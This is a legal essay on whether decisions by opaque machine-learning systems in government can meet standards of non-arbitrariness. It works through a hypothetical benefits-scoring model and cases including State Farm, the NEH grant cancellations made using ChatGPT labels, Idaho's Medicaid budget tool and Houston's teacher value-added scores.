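# Can decisions by opaque learned systems meet legal standards of non-arbitrariness?

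## What law means by an arbitrary decision, and how a learned system decides

In law, a decision is arbitrary if it fails a legal test of reasons, foreseeability, individualized assessment or consistency, whether or not chance played a part. Most legal systems forbid public authorities to decide arbitrarily when they cut off a benefit, detain a migrant or revoke a license, and courts can set such decisions aside. Judges and legislators developed these tests with human officials in mind, but agencies now also rely on learned systems, which are programs that get their rule for turning inputs into outputs from data instead of from a human author. By 2020, a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States had found 157 uses of artificial intelligence and machine learning across 64 federal agencies, according to *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*.

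Many learned systems are opaque, meaning that the people who use, review or are subject to them cannot follow how they work. Legal scholars disagree about how much this matters. Some think opacity erodes accountability and makes existing legal requirements impossible to meet, while others think the worry is exaggerated. A middle group thinks agencies will satisfy the letter of the law fairly often, and wants the law changed for that reason.

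### Five meanings of "arbitrary"

Whether a decision was random is a poor guide to whether courts forbid it, although "arbitrary" often means random in everyday speech. The Idaho Legislature's *Tie votes in county elections* (1970) requires tied candidates to appear before the county clerk, where the tie "shall be determined by a toss of a coin". The clerk of Jerome County tossed a coin in May 2026 after two candidates for a party committee seat got 75 votes each, as KIVI-TV reported in *Jerome County Republican precinct committee race settled by coin toss*. In November 2026 officials in Spring Lake Park, Minnesota, were preparing to draw the next mayor's name from a bag because both candidates had 1,401 votes. *Mayoral race could be decided by which name is drawn from bag* (Sanders, 2026) cites a 2014 count of 35 states that break ties by some kind of lot.

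A Virginia judge also tossed a coin, to decide which parent would get the better share of a holiday with their child, and the state's supreme court removed him from office. In *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. Shull*, Justice Keenan (2007) wrote that such a toss exposes litigants to games of chance "without regard to the evidence or applicable law". The court thought other things the judge had done were worse, so the coin toss alone might not have led to his removal. The Idaho clerk's toss was different because only votes count in an election, and those were tied. The legislature had also chosen the coin toss in advance, for everyone. The judge had evidence and law that could have decided the parents' dispute, but he used neither.

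A decision that involves no chance is still arbitrary if it lacks adequate reasons. Joel Judulang had lived lawfully in the United States since 1974 when the government moved to deport him over an old manslaughter conviction. The Board of Immigration Appeals refused to let him apply for a waiver. Under its rule, a person could apply only if the set of crimes behind the deportation charge closely matched a set that the immigration statute used for refusing people entry. Judulang's sets diverged because one of them included offenses such as simple assault and minor burglary, which had nothing to do with him. Anyone could repeat the comparison and get the same answer, but Justice Kagan (2011), writing for the US Supreme Court in *Judulang v. Holder*, held the rule arbitrary because the difference between the sets was "as extraneous to the merits of the case as a coin flip".

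The government also defended its rule as old and cheap to run. Kagan replied that deciding by coin flip would also be cheap, and would be as arbitrary on the thousandth try as on the first. Both replies are relevant to software, since uniformity and low cost are the usual arguments for buying it.

A decision can also be arbitrary because nobody could have foreseen it. Foreseeability is the degree to which a person can tell in advance, from public rules, how a decision-maker will treat given facts. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a case about secret surveillance, the European Court of Human Rights held that the law must define the scope of officials' discretion, and how they may use it, clearly enough to protect people against arbitrary interference. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 35* (2014), which interprets the treaty right to liberty, includes "lack of predictability"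 among the elements of arbitrariness. On the committee's reading, a detention can be arbitrary even if it complies with a country's own law.

The same document gives an example of a decision that disregards the person. Officials may briefly hold asylum seekers who entered unlawfully, to record their claims and establish who they are. To hold them longer while those claims are pending, officials need reasons specific to the individual, such as a likelihood that this person will abscond. They must look at relevant factors "case by case" and may not apply a mandatory rule to a broad category. Individualized assessment therefore means considering the person's own relevant circumstances, including those that a system's data do not record. For example, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, recount that an assessor for a state home-care program entered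 "none" in a field about foot problems because the person was an amputee.

A blunt rule can still be lawful. In 1960 the US Federal Aviation Administration barred anyone who had reached 60 from piloting airline flights, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, points out that many pilots over 60 had a far lower risk than many younger colleagues, and that medical records would have separated high-risk from low-risk pilots better than age did. Agencies constantly write such rules, and a pilot of 59 can at least foresee when the rule will apply to him. Foreseeability can conflict with individualized assessment, and how much of each a decision needs depends on the law that governs it.

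The last complaint is that a decision is inconsistent with like cases. This was also a fault in Judulang's case, where an official could charge some people with the same manslaughter under either of two headings. Only one heading left a waiver open, so two people in identical positions could fare differently depending on who handled the file. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan separate inconsistency from lack of reasons with the example of a track coach who picks the team by the color of the runners' sneakers. Even if the coach applies that rule consistently, it is arbitrary because sneaker color does nothing to help the team win.

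These examples leave four legal tests, because chance is not a separate test. A lottery is unlawful only when it displaces reasons, rules or facts that should have governed the case. Philosophers disagree on the separate question of whether an arbitrary decision also morally wrongs the person.

### Whom the tests bind

In the United States, the main source of law on arbitrary decisions is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs federal agencies. *Review of Agency Determinations of Policy*, part of an open law casebook, explains that section 706(2)(A) lets a court strike down an action clearly within an agency's powers if the agency acted arbitrarily or capriciously. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits how government may take away a person's liberty or property, and courts count some welfare benefits as property.

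In Europe the tests rest largely on the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 protects private and family life, home and correspondence, and the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) describes the article's primary purpose as protection against arbitrary interference by a public authority. Any interference must be "in accordance with the law", and since *Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984) the Court has read that phrase as setting a standard for the quality of the law itself. A statute that gives an official unlimited discretion does not meet that standard. Courts in England and other common-law countries reach similar results through judicial review, in which a judge can quash a public body's decision because it was irrational, procedurally unfair, or made without regard to relevant considerations.

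The law described so far applies to the state. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that private companies are often free to make poorly reasoned or even completely arbitrary decisions. The usual justification is that a person turned away by one lender can try another, and that a lender who rejects good customers for silly reasons should lose business to competitors. Someone who loses a state benefit can't apply to another state instead. Some laws do limit private decisions, however. Discrimination law binds employers and lenders, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts certain fully automated decisions by both companies and public bodies.

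European thinking may be moving further in that direction. In December 2025 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, updated its checklist for assessing the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission adopts its Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025) lists technological change and growing private-sector influence among the reasons for the update. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2026), the new text puts more emphasis on abuse of power "at all levels". However, the checklist creates no enforceable duties, and a claimant against a company still needs a specific statute.

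### From past claims to a score

For much government software, programmers write code that applies rules officials have already adopted. To build a learned system, developers instead collect past cases and have a computer find a rule that fits them. The rule may imitate what human decision-makers did in those cases, or it may predict a later event, such as whether a borrower will repay.

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office wants to find claims it is overpaying. It gathers several years of past claims that its auditors checked. Each comes with the facts from the claim form (reported income, hours worked, household size and so on) and a label, which is 1 if the auditors found an overpayment and 0 if they did not. Training a model on examples whose answers are known is called supervised learning. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns the facts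 of a claim into a score *s* between 0 and 1.

At the start the weights are more or less meaningless and the scores are bad. Training improves them by attaching a penalty to each error. With *y* as the label, a common choice is

penalty = −[*y* ln *s* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *s*)].

The penalty for a score of 0.62 is 0.48 if the claim did involve an overpayment and 0.97 if it did not. The computer gradually adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty over all the past claims. The developers then estimate how often the model will be wrong on new claims by testing it on claims they kept out of the training.

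The model gives Ana's claim a score of 0.62, which the office reads as a 62% chance of an overpayment. The office has set its cut-off, the lowest score that triggers a decision, at 0.60, so Ana's benefit stops. Suppose also that her income for the month looks high because her employer paid her three months of back wages at once, and that the claim form has no field for this.

A score of 0.62 means a 62% chance of overpayment only if the model is well calibrated, that is, if about 62 of every 100 claims with scores near 0.62 did involve an overpayment. Even then, about 38 of every 100 people with Ana's score were paid correctly, and they lose their money too. The score describes a group of claims that resemble hers in the recorded facts. Bell argues that experts can describe what people with a certain combination of attributes generally warrant, but cannot claim to have shown that any particular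 one of them deserves it.

People at the office also made choices that the data did not settle. They chose the cut-off, and at 0.65 Ana would have kept her benefit with nothing different about her or the model. They also chose what to predict. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss a health-care algorithm that was meant to identify the patients who would gain most from extra care. Its developers had it predict costs, and it underestimated the needs of Black patients because the health system spent less on them than on equally sick patients of other races. Similarly, if the auditors at Ana's office counted overpayments that its own clerks had caused, the model has partly learned to predict clerical error, and claimants bear the consequences.

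Real agencies have mostly been more careful than Ana's office, which takes benefits away on the score alone. Bell reports that the US Social Security Administration has used a model to estimate which disability claims were likely to succeed and moved those up the queue, but a judge still decided each one. *Machine Rulemaking* describes a hypothetical further step, in which the agency's model approves the claims most likely to succeed by itself and sends the least likely to a slower track.

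Nothing in this process is random. Ana's office froze the model's weights after training, so the same entries will produce 0.62 every time. *Machine Rulemaking* describes models as changing while they are in use, which is true of some models but not of this one.

### Secrecy and complexity

When Ana asks why her benefit stopped, the office may know the answer but refuse to give it. The vendor may treat the model as a trade secret, or officials may fear that claimants would tailor their forms to it. This is opacity through secrecy, where somebody knows how the system works and a court or legislature can order that person to disclose it.

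Such an order does not remove opacity caused by complexity. The office could give Ana the full list of weights, perhaps millions of them, and neither she nor anyone she hired could tell from them why her claim scored 0.62 and not 0.55. According to *Machine Rulemaking*, even the designers cannot explain conceptually how the individual inputs affected the output in a given case. Secrecy and complexity can occur separately or together. A ten-line points table kept in a locked drawer, for example, is secret but simple. Complexity is also partly a choice, since developers can build some models that people can follow, at least for some tasks.

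Bell adds that even if people fully understood a model, they might not know why the correlations it uses hold. A model might, for example, predict the style of shoe a person likes from the fruit that person buys for breakfast. Unlike the matching of crime lists in Judulang's case, such a correlation does predict something, but Bell doubts that the public would accept a law based on it, however accurate it was.

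The designers of a complex model can still give system-level reasons, which are reasons for building and using the system as it is. These cover its purpose, design and data, what it predicts, where it fits in the office's work, and how often it erred in testing. Case-level reasons explain why a particular person got a particular decision. Ana's office can say that it wants to stop overpayments, that it trained the model on audited claims, and how often the model is right. It cannot say what in her file pushed the score above 0.60. Complexity mainly takes away case-level reasons, while secrecy can keep both kinds from her.

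### Four questions about Ana's benefit

A decision-maker can pass one of the legal tests and fail another. An office that stopped the benefits of everyone born on an odd-numbered day, and announced this in advance, would act foreseeably and consistently but without a defensible reason. A caseworker who attended closely to each claimant might still treat like cases differently from one week to the next. Whether an opaque learned system decides arbitrarily therefore has to be asked separately under each of the four tests.

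The question about reasons is whether the office has an adequate ground for stopping Ana's payments and can state it, and whether system-level reasons are enough for that. The question about foreseeability is whether Ana could have told from public rules that someone with facts like hers would lose the benefit. The office can easily publish the figure 0.60, but that is of little use to someone who cannot work out her own score. Individualized assessment depends on whether anyone will consider the back wages, for which the form has no field. Consistency depends on whether another claimant who matched Ana in every respect relevant under benefits law would also have lost her money.

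## The duty to give reasons

Suppose Ana's office is a federal agency and she sues it. The judge would first ask why the office stopped her payments, whether the evidence in front of it supported that reason, and whether it was the real reason. These questions would come before any inquiry into whether the office had really overpaid her. The US Supreme Court developed these questions in cases about human officials, and legal scholars disagree about whether an agency that relies on an opaque system can answer them.

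### What a reviewing court asks

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the US Department of Transportation told carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seatbelts, starting with 1982 models. In 1981 its safety agency dropped the requirement. Most carmakers were planning to install automatic belts that people could detach, so the agency doubted that the rule would save many lives. Justice White held that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had not discussed an obvious alternative, which was to require airbags.

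Courts still use the test in White's opinion. An agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation, with a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. It acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, or entirely ignores an important aspect of the problem. Its decision is also arbitrary if its explanation contradicts the evidence, or is too implausible to be explained by a difference of opinion among experts.

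Courts apply this test only to the reasons the agency gave when it acted. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganizing, because it thought earlier court rulings on the duties of trustees required this. The Supreme Court disagreed, and it refused to uphold the order on a better ground that the commission had not used. The commission then issued much the same order again, relying instead on its own experience and the statute, and the Court upheld it in 1947. A court can therefore reject a decision that the agency could have justified lawfully, and the agency's lawyers cannot supply the better reason in court.

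The stated reason must also be genuine. In 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice Roberts found that the evidence could have supported asking about citizenship. He still sent the decision back because the voting-rights reason appeared contrived.

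Judges often apply these requirements leniently. They may not replace the agency's judgment with their own, and they will uphold a poorly written explanation if they can reasonably discern how the agency reached its decision. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), decided in the same month as *State Farm*, the Court accepted a nuclear regulator's assumption that permanently stored waste would leak nothing. It said that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. An agency would cite that case to defend a predictive model.

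### Whether a score can be a reason

The argument that an opaque system cannot satisfy these requirements goes roughly as follows:

1. A court may uphold a decision only on the ground on which the agency acted.
2. When an agency acts on a model's score, its ground in each case is whatever led the model to give that score.
3. If the model is opaque, nobody at the agency can say what that was.
4. The agency therefore cannot state its ground, and anything it offers later is a guess.
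5. So a court may not uphold the decision.

Arvind Salem's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026) makes a similar argument and extends it to improper factors. An agency cannot know exactly which factors influenced a model's output. If one of them was a factor that Congress ruled out, an agency that follows the model's recommendation has relied on that factor too. Salem gives the example of a hiring model that Amazon trained on résumés mostly from men. The model gave lower scores to résumés that contained the word "women's", and Amazon abandoned it because the team could not guarantee that no other bias remained. Asking the model for an explanation may not help, since the explanation may differ from what produced the output.

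Cary Coglianese and David Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, reach the opposite conclusion. They think an agency gives sufficient reasons if it explains an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. In effect they reject the second step. On their view, the agency has to justify its choice to use this system for this task, and it can do that without explaining how the system produced any particular score. Ana's office can give such system-level reasons, and if its model finds overpayments reliably, the office has a rational ground for following it. Coglianese and Lehr add that the law has never required anything close to total transparency from government.

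The example of a thermometer shows why this is attractive. A health inspector who closes a restaurant because its refrigerator is at 12°C does not have to explain how the sensor works. It is enough that the thermometer is accurate and that the rules set a maximum below 12°C. But the thermometer measures the temperature, which is what the rules limit, whereas Ana's score describes a group of similar claims. Benefits law makes her payments depend on her own income and circumstances.

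In their reply, Coglianese and Lehr also assume that the agency has system-level reasons to give, and sometimes it has none. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, point out that governments often buy learned systems through ordinary purchasing. The vendor's engineers then decide what the system should predict and how to trade one kind of error against another. Those are policy choices, but no official has deliberated over them, the public has had no say, and a judge has no factual record to examine. Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that such choices fail the arbitrary-and-capricious test unless the agency goes through a reasoned process of its own, with enough technical expertise to understand what it is choosing.

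This criticism doesn't apply to an agency that did the work, but some agencies that want to do it may be unable to. Salem notes that commercial licenses often leave a product's architecture and training data under the vendor's control, and that over half of the agencies in a Government Accountability Office study mainly bought their generative AI instead of developing it.

Salem goes further and suggests that an agency using a model trained on social media is in some respect considering race, because racist remarks are common there. That stretches the word "considering", because a model can learn from racist text without a person's race affecting a particular output. An agency can partly check for such an effect by changing only the race in a file and running the model again. If it has never done this, it has little to tell a judge who asks about improper factors. The problem is worse with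 a general-purpose language model than with Ana's. Her office at least knows which facts its model receives, while a language model has learned associations from an enormous quantity of text that the agency has never seen.

In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, Katherine Strandburg (2019) takes a position between the two camps. She compares designing a decision tool to writing a regulation, and finds that designers can explain a good deal even about an inscrutable tool. Their explanations serve many of the same purposes as explanations in rulemaking, but it is still hard to tell whether the tool's criteria will work in unusual cases or new situations. If Ana's office had written a rule that stopped payments whenever a month's income passed some limit, an experienced clerk might have read it and asked about people who get their back wages all at once. Nobody can read the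 model that way. If there were few such people, it could get every one of them wrong and still have excellent average accuracy.

### When the reasons must be about Ana

Who is right depends on which decision the court is reviewing. System-level reasons should suffice when someone challenges the adoption of the system, much as an agency can defend a regulation without discussing each person it will affect. They should also suffice when the system only directs officials' attention, for example by putting Ana's claim near the top of a pile for auditing. She has lost nothing yet, and American courts give agencies wide latitude over whom to investigate. The office would still need to show that it had tested the model and that the model did not select people on forbidden grounds.

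Stopping Ana's benefit is different because her entitlement depends on facts about her. The office must find, based on evidence, that she received more than the law allowed. An auditor might open the file because of the score, see the high monthly income, and stop the payments because of that income. The decision then rests on the income, so it does not matter that nobody can explain the score, and the second step of the skeptics' argument fails. Ana can also answer this reason by producing her employer's letter about the back wages.

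If the office acts on the score alone, the most it can honestly tell her is that about 62 of every 100 similar claims involved an overpayment. Even if true, that isn't a finding about her income. It lacks the connection that *State Farm* requires between the facts and the choice, because the office never established the fact that would justify the choice. The skeptics' second step is therefore correct when the score is the only basis for the decision.

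Section 555(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act also requires an agency that denies a written application to give, normally, a brief statement of its grounds. One sentence about the applicant's income would usually be enough. An agency that has looked into the case can easily provide this, but one that has only a score will find it harder. This conclusion about scores is an inference from a statute and cases that concern human officials, so a court could disagree and, for example, treat a very accurate score as sufficient evidence of an overpayment.

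Some statutes require a prediction, such as whether a detained migrant is likely to abscond. A well-tested score is evidence on that question, but whether it is enough evidence about one person is a matter of individualized assessment.

### The humanities grants

In 2025 federal officials used a chatbot to write reasons for canceling grants. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds work such as books, archives and museum exhibitions. Outside experts, NEH staff and an advisory council normally review an application before the chair decides. In early April 2025, the government terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (May 2026), Judge McMahon described how officials had chosen the grants.

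President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion", or DEI. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated how closely each was related to DEI and a few other subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body created in 2025, then took over. Both were in their twenties and had no experience of awarding grants. Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "N/A", so he submitted the grants' short descriptions to ChatGPT.

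Fox gave ChatGPT the same prompt each time. It began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and included the instructions "Respond factually in less than 120 characters" and "Begin with ‘Yes.’ or ‘No.’ followed by a brief explanation." Fox did not define DEI, and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications.

With a question as loose as "relate at all", ChatGPT classified some unlikely projects as DEI. A scholarly edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome qualified because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". A plan to restore a Dutch colonial house in Albany qualified because it celebrated the architecture and culture of that period. A history of how the plastics industry had won over city officials also qualified. For the Boston Symphony Orchestra's plan to digitize old radio broadcasts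 of its Boston Pops concerts, ChatGPT's stated reason was that the project would promote inclusion "by sharing valuable cultural heritage".

Two of the answers are also relevant to consistency. One grant was for discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans, and ChatGPT answered yes because the project recognized the veterans' contributions. Another would have brought veterans and other West Texans together to discuss war literature. ChatGPT answered no, and the reason it gave was that this project "focuses on veterans".

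Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets he used to draw up the list of cancellations. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, did not know that ChatGPT had written the answers. He asked DOGE to spare the projects whose rationale showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. In all, 1,057 grants labeled as DEI lost their funding. Most of the other cancelled grants lost theirs because the previous administration had awarded them, and only about 40 grants from that period kept their funding.

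The grantees learned none of this from their termination letters, which DOGE staff sent out over McDonald's name. One version told every recipient that the grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and that the NEH was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". It did not mention DEI, ChatGPT or the recipient's project. A historian of Rome could have objected that inscribed laws have nothing to do with DEI, but would not have known from the letter that DEI was the issue.

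### What the judge decided about reasons

The grantees sued under the Administrative Procedure Act as well as the Constitution. Under the act, a court reviews the "whole record", meaning everything the decision-makers directly or indirectly considered. The government handed over 27 documents. On December 18, 2025, McMahon ruled that these could not be the whole record, because they contained no contemporaneous explanation of how officials selected the grants, who applied the criteria, or what information they looked at. Without that explanation, she could not tell whether the agency had examined the relevant data or ignored an important aspect of the problem, as *State Farm* requires. The government could not replace the missing explanation with reasons it thought of later.

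According to the Southern District of New York's *The Authors Guild v. NEH* (2026), the judge ordered the government to finish a proper search for documents by January 16, 2026, and to make four officials available for questioning by the end of that month. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. Only these documents disclosed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT.

For the duty to give reasons, this ruling matters more than the final judgment. McMahon's reasoning implies that when officials use prompts and outputs to decide, both belong in the record, and an agency can't omit them from the file it gives a court. Disclosure overcame the secrecy in this case, but the system's complexity remains an obstacle because the documents show what ChatGPT answered about each project and not how it arrived at those answers.

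On May 7, 2026, McMahon declared the terminations unlawful and barred the government from giving effect to them, though she did not order it to pay out any money. She relied on three grounds:

- Congress had given DOGE no authority over NEH grants.
- The terminations violated the First Amendment, because officials had targeted grants for viewpoints they associated with DEI and for their link to the Biden administration.
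- The terminations violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because officials had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to pick out grants.

McMahon did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. In a preliminary order for the Southern District of New York (2025), she had thought the grantees were likely to win on those claims too. But two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had cast doubt on whether ordinary federal trial courts may hear such claims about canceled grants. The claims may instead belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. Since the grantees had won on other grounds and would gain nothing more, McMahon did not resolve the question. Her judgment therefore does not hold that an agency acts arbitrarily under the act when it relies on a system it cannot explain.

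None of McMahon's three grounds depended on how bad the rationales were. She wrote of the "utter lack of reasoning" behind many of them and mocked several at length, and these passages might be mistaken for a holding on arbitrariness. On the free-speech claim, she said it made no difference whether the labels were coherent, because officials had set out to eliminate grants they associated with disfavored ideas. She came closest to the question of arbitrariness in an alternative argument on equal protection. She wrote that the terminations would fail even if the government needed only a rational link to a legitimate aim, because a project's connection with Black or Jewish history is no measure of merit or waste. That argument concerns the criteria officials used, and would apply equally to a list they had drawn up by hand.

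Government lawyers suggested that any viewpoint discrimination was attributable to ChatGPT. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, and that classifications the government adopts are its own "for constitutional purposes". If courts take the same view under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency will have to defend whatever its system produces as if an employee had written it. That would support the skeptics' second step, at least where the agency adopts the output without checking it.

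Even so, the case does not settle the dispute between the skeptics and Coglianese and Lehr, because DOGE would have failed under either standard. Fox could not have explained the design or basic functioning of his method. He had left its central term undefined, and neither he nor the government could identify a grant he had spared after reviewing ChatGPT's DEI rationale and disagreeing with it. A harder case would involve an agency that had a lawful aim and a carefully tested model but still could not explain why it had decided against a particular person.

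The grantees in the Authors Guild's half of the case expressly preserved their Administrative Procedure Act claim for appeal. McMahon said she would wait for the Supreme Court to rule on the merits before deciding such claims, and other trial judges do not have to follow her judgment. In a similar dispute over jurisdiction, the government asked the federal appeals court in Boston in October 2026 to overturn a ruling that restored nearly $2.7 billion in research grants to Harvard, arguing that only the Court of Federal Claims could decide the matter. The three judges seemed skeptical, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). If the government's view prevails, grantees may find it hard to get any court to ask *State Farm*'s questions.

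### Reasons that answer the person

Canadian courts expect officials to give reasons that address the concerns of the person affected. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living in Canada under false names. When his parents' identities came out, the registrar of citizenship canceled his citizenship certificate, relying on an exception to citizenship by birth for the children of a foreign government's representatives or employees. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held her decision unreasonable. She had not addressed several strong arguments, made by Vavilov, that the exception covered only parents with diplomatic immunity.

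The Court said that where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker must use them to justify the decision to the people it affects; it is not enough that the decision could be justified. The reasons must grapple with the main points those people raised, but they need not be perfect or reply to every argument. The more a person stands to lose, the more the reasons must show that the decision-maker considered the consequences for that person.

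Ana would do better under this standard. If she wrote to the office about her back wages, its reply would have to address them. Citing the model's error rate, however low, would not be enough, because that would not respond to what she said. An American judge could reach a similar result by calling the back wages an important aspect of the problem, but American law puts less weight on whether the agency replied to her in particular.

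The Canadian standard does not forbid the use of software in making decisions. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit complained that the immigration department had used a processing tool called Chinook, which he described as artificial intelligence. Justice Brown of the Federal Court found that a visa officer had made the decision, and that the court should assess the decision and the record in the usual way, whether or not artificial intelligence had played a part. He upheld the refusal because the officer's reasons were good enough without explaining how the software worked.

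## The chance to check and contest a decision

If the office told Ana about the suspected overpayment before stopping her benefit, she could clear up the mistake with a letter from her employer and would not need to sue. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process, which binds both states and federal agencies, often requires officials to give people this kind of chance. Under procedural due process, a decision is arbitrary if the person had no notice of its grounds, no opportunity to answer them, or no way to check it for error.

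### How much process Ana is due

The leading case concerns a man named Eldridge, who lost his Social Security disability benefits when officials concluded that he had recovered. He argued that they owed him a hearing before they stopped the payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It named three factors that determine how much procedure the government owes someone:

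- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk that the existing procedures will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

Eldridge lost partly because disability recipients already had considerable protection. Before stopping payments, officials had to warn the recipient, summarize their evidence, give his representative access to the file and let him reply in writing. He could have a full hearing afterwards and receive the missed payments if he won. The Court contrasted disability recipients with the welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), who had a right to a hearing first because they might have nothing to live on while they waited. Disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need.

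On the first factor, Ana is closer to the welfare recipients, since her benefit depends on her income. The second also favors her, because about 38 of every 100 people with her score were paid correctly, and the office would catch many of these errors if it told claimants which entry looks wrong and waited for a reply. On the third, the office would have to pay staff to read the replies and keep paying benefits in the meantime, some of which it might never recover. Those costs seem modest compared with the risk of wrongly stopping benefits. A court would probably require at least notice and a chance to respond before the payments stop.

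The notice would have to raise a specific issue that she could answer. A letter questioning her income for the month would prompt her to mention back wages, but one giving only a model's score of 0.62 for her claim would not.

### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho's Medicaid program pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. In 2011 the state's Department of Health and Welfare told participants it was reducing their budgets. The plaintiffs' *Class Action Complaint* alleged cuts of as much as 42%, made with methods that the department called "secrets".

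Judge Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho explained the methods in his *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. An assessor visits each participant and records, for example, whether she needs supervision, assistance or total support using the toilet. Software starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each entry. For one plaintiff, K.C., it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. The department had built the tool by running past participants' records through statistical software, so it was a learned system, though a very simple one.

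The department started with 3,512 records, but the software could use only 733. Many records had identification numbers that matched nothing in the department's systems, and one listed a budget of $24 million. Officials estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. They said the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics", since hundreds of people still had inadequate budgets. Staff had once reviewed some budgets by hand and raised 62% of them. That is not the tool's overall error rate, because people with inadequate budgets were presumably the most likely to ask for a review.

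Despite so many errors, participants had no good way to appeal. Managers would raise a budget on appeal only for "health and safety", a phrase that nobody had defined, and they did not explain their refusals. The assessor scored each participant's abilities in a booklet, where a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could not bring this booklet to a hearing because its publisher wanted it kept confidential. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help them.

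On March 28, 2016, Winmill decided much of the case for the plaintiffs without a trial. He held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived participants of their property, in violation of due process. He also found violations in the appeals process. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair the tool, so he gave the department 90 days to file plans for:

- improving the tool and testing it regularly
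- letting participants see the relevant parts of the scoring booklet and use them in an appeal
- defining "health and safety"
- finding a competent helper for each participant before confirming a cut

A *Declaratory Judgment* in the case also gave participants the right to inspect and copy the department's budgeting methods, software and data.

The department agreed in a settlement to replace the tool, and chose the Supports Intensity Scale, an assessment whose publisher refused to let participants see the scoring manual. In the same court's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), Magistrate Judge Dale would not let the department withhold the manual altogether. Without the manual, she wrote, the assessment "remains a black box for participants", who could not show that an assessor had applied it wrongly. She doubted that the department's offer to have a second assessor repeat the assessment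 would solve the problem. She was more open to the plaintiffs' proposal that independent assessors who had the manual help participants and testify for them.

The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to start again. In his *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill held the department in civil contempt for failing to introduce a new tool by June 2022. He thought the department had chosen the scale reasonably but had later delayed the project without asking the court. He ordered it to pay for a year of monitoring by the plaintiffs' lawyers. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents the plaintiffs, wrote on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* page, updated in November 2025, that the state still had no fair new system. According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, each participant's budget stays at the highest level it has reached since July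 2011.

### Houston's teacher scores

Anyone who had Idaho's list of amounts could redo the sum for K.C., but teachers in Houston faced dismissal over scores that neither they nor their employer could recompute. Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston Independent School District rated many teachers with a statistical model owned by SAS, a software company. The model compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the statewide average. Software then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five bands. A teacher at −2.01 fell into the lowest band and one at −1.99 did not, although the plaintiffs' expert saw no meaningful difference between them.

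The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued, and the district asked for judgment without a trial. In his *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Magistrate Judge Smith let the procedural due process claim go forward and dismissed the other three.

Under the case law that bound Smith, a public school must tell a teacher why it is dismissing her in enough detail for her "to show any error that may exist". SAS treated its software as a trade secret, and the district did not audit the scores it received. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores even with much more access than a teacher would get. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not promptly correct an individual score. It said that doing so would require paying for a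 new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. Smith concluded that a teacher could not be sure of her own score without the data behind all the others.

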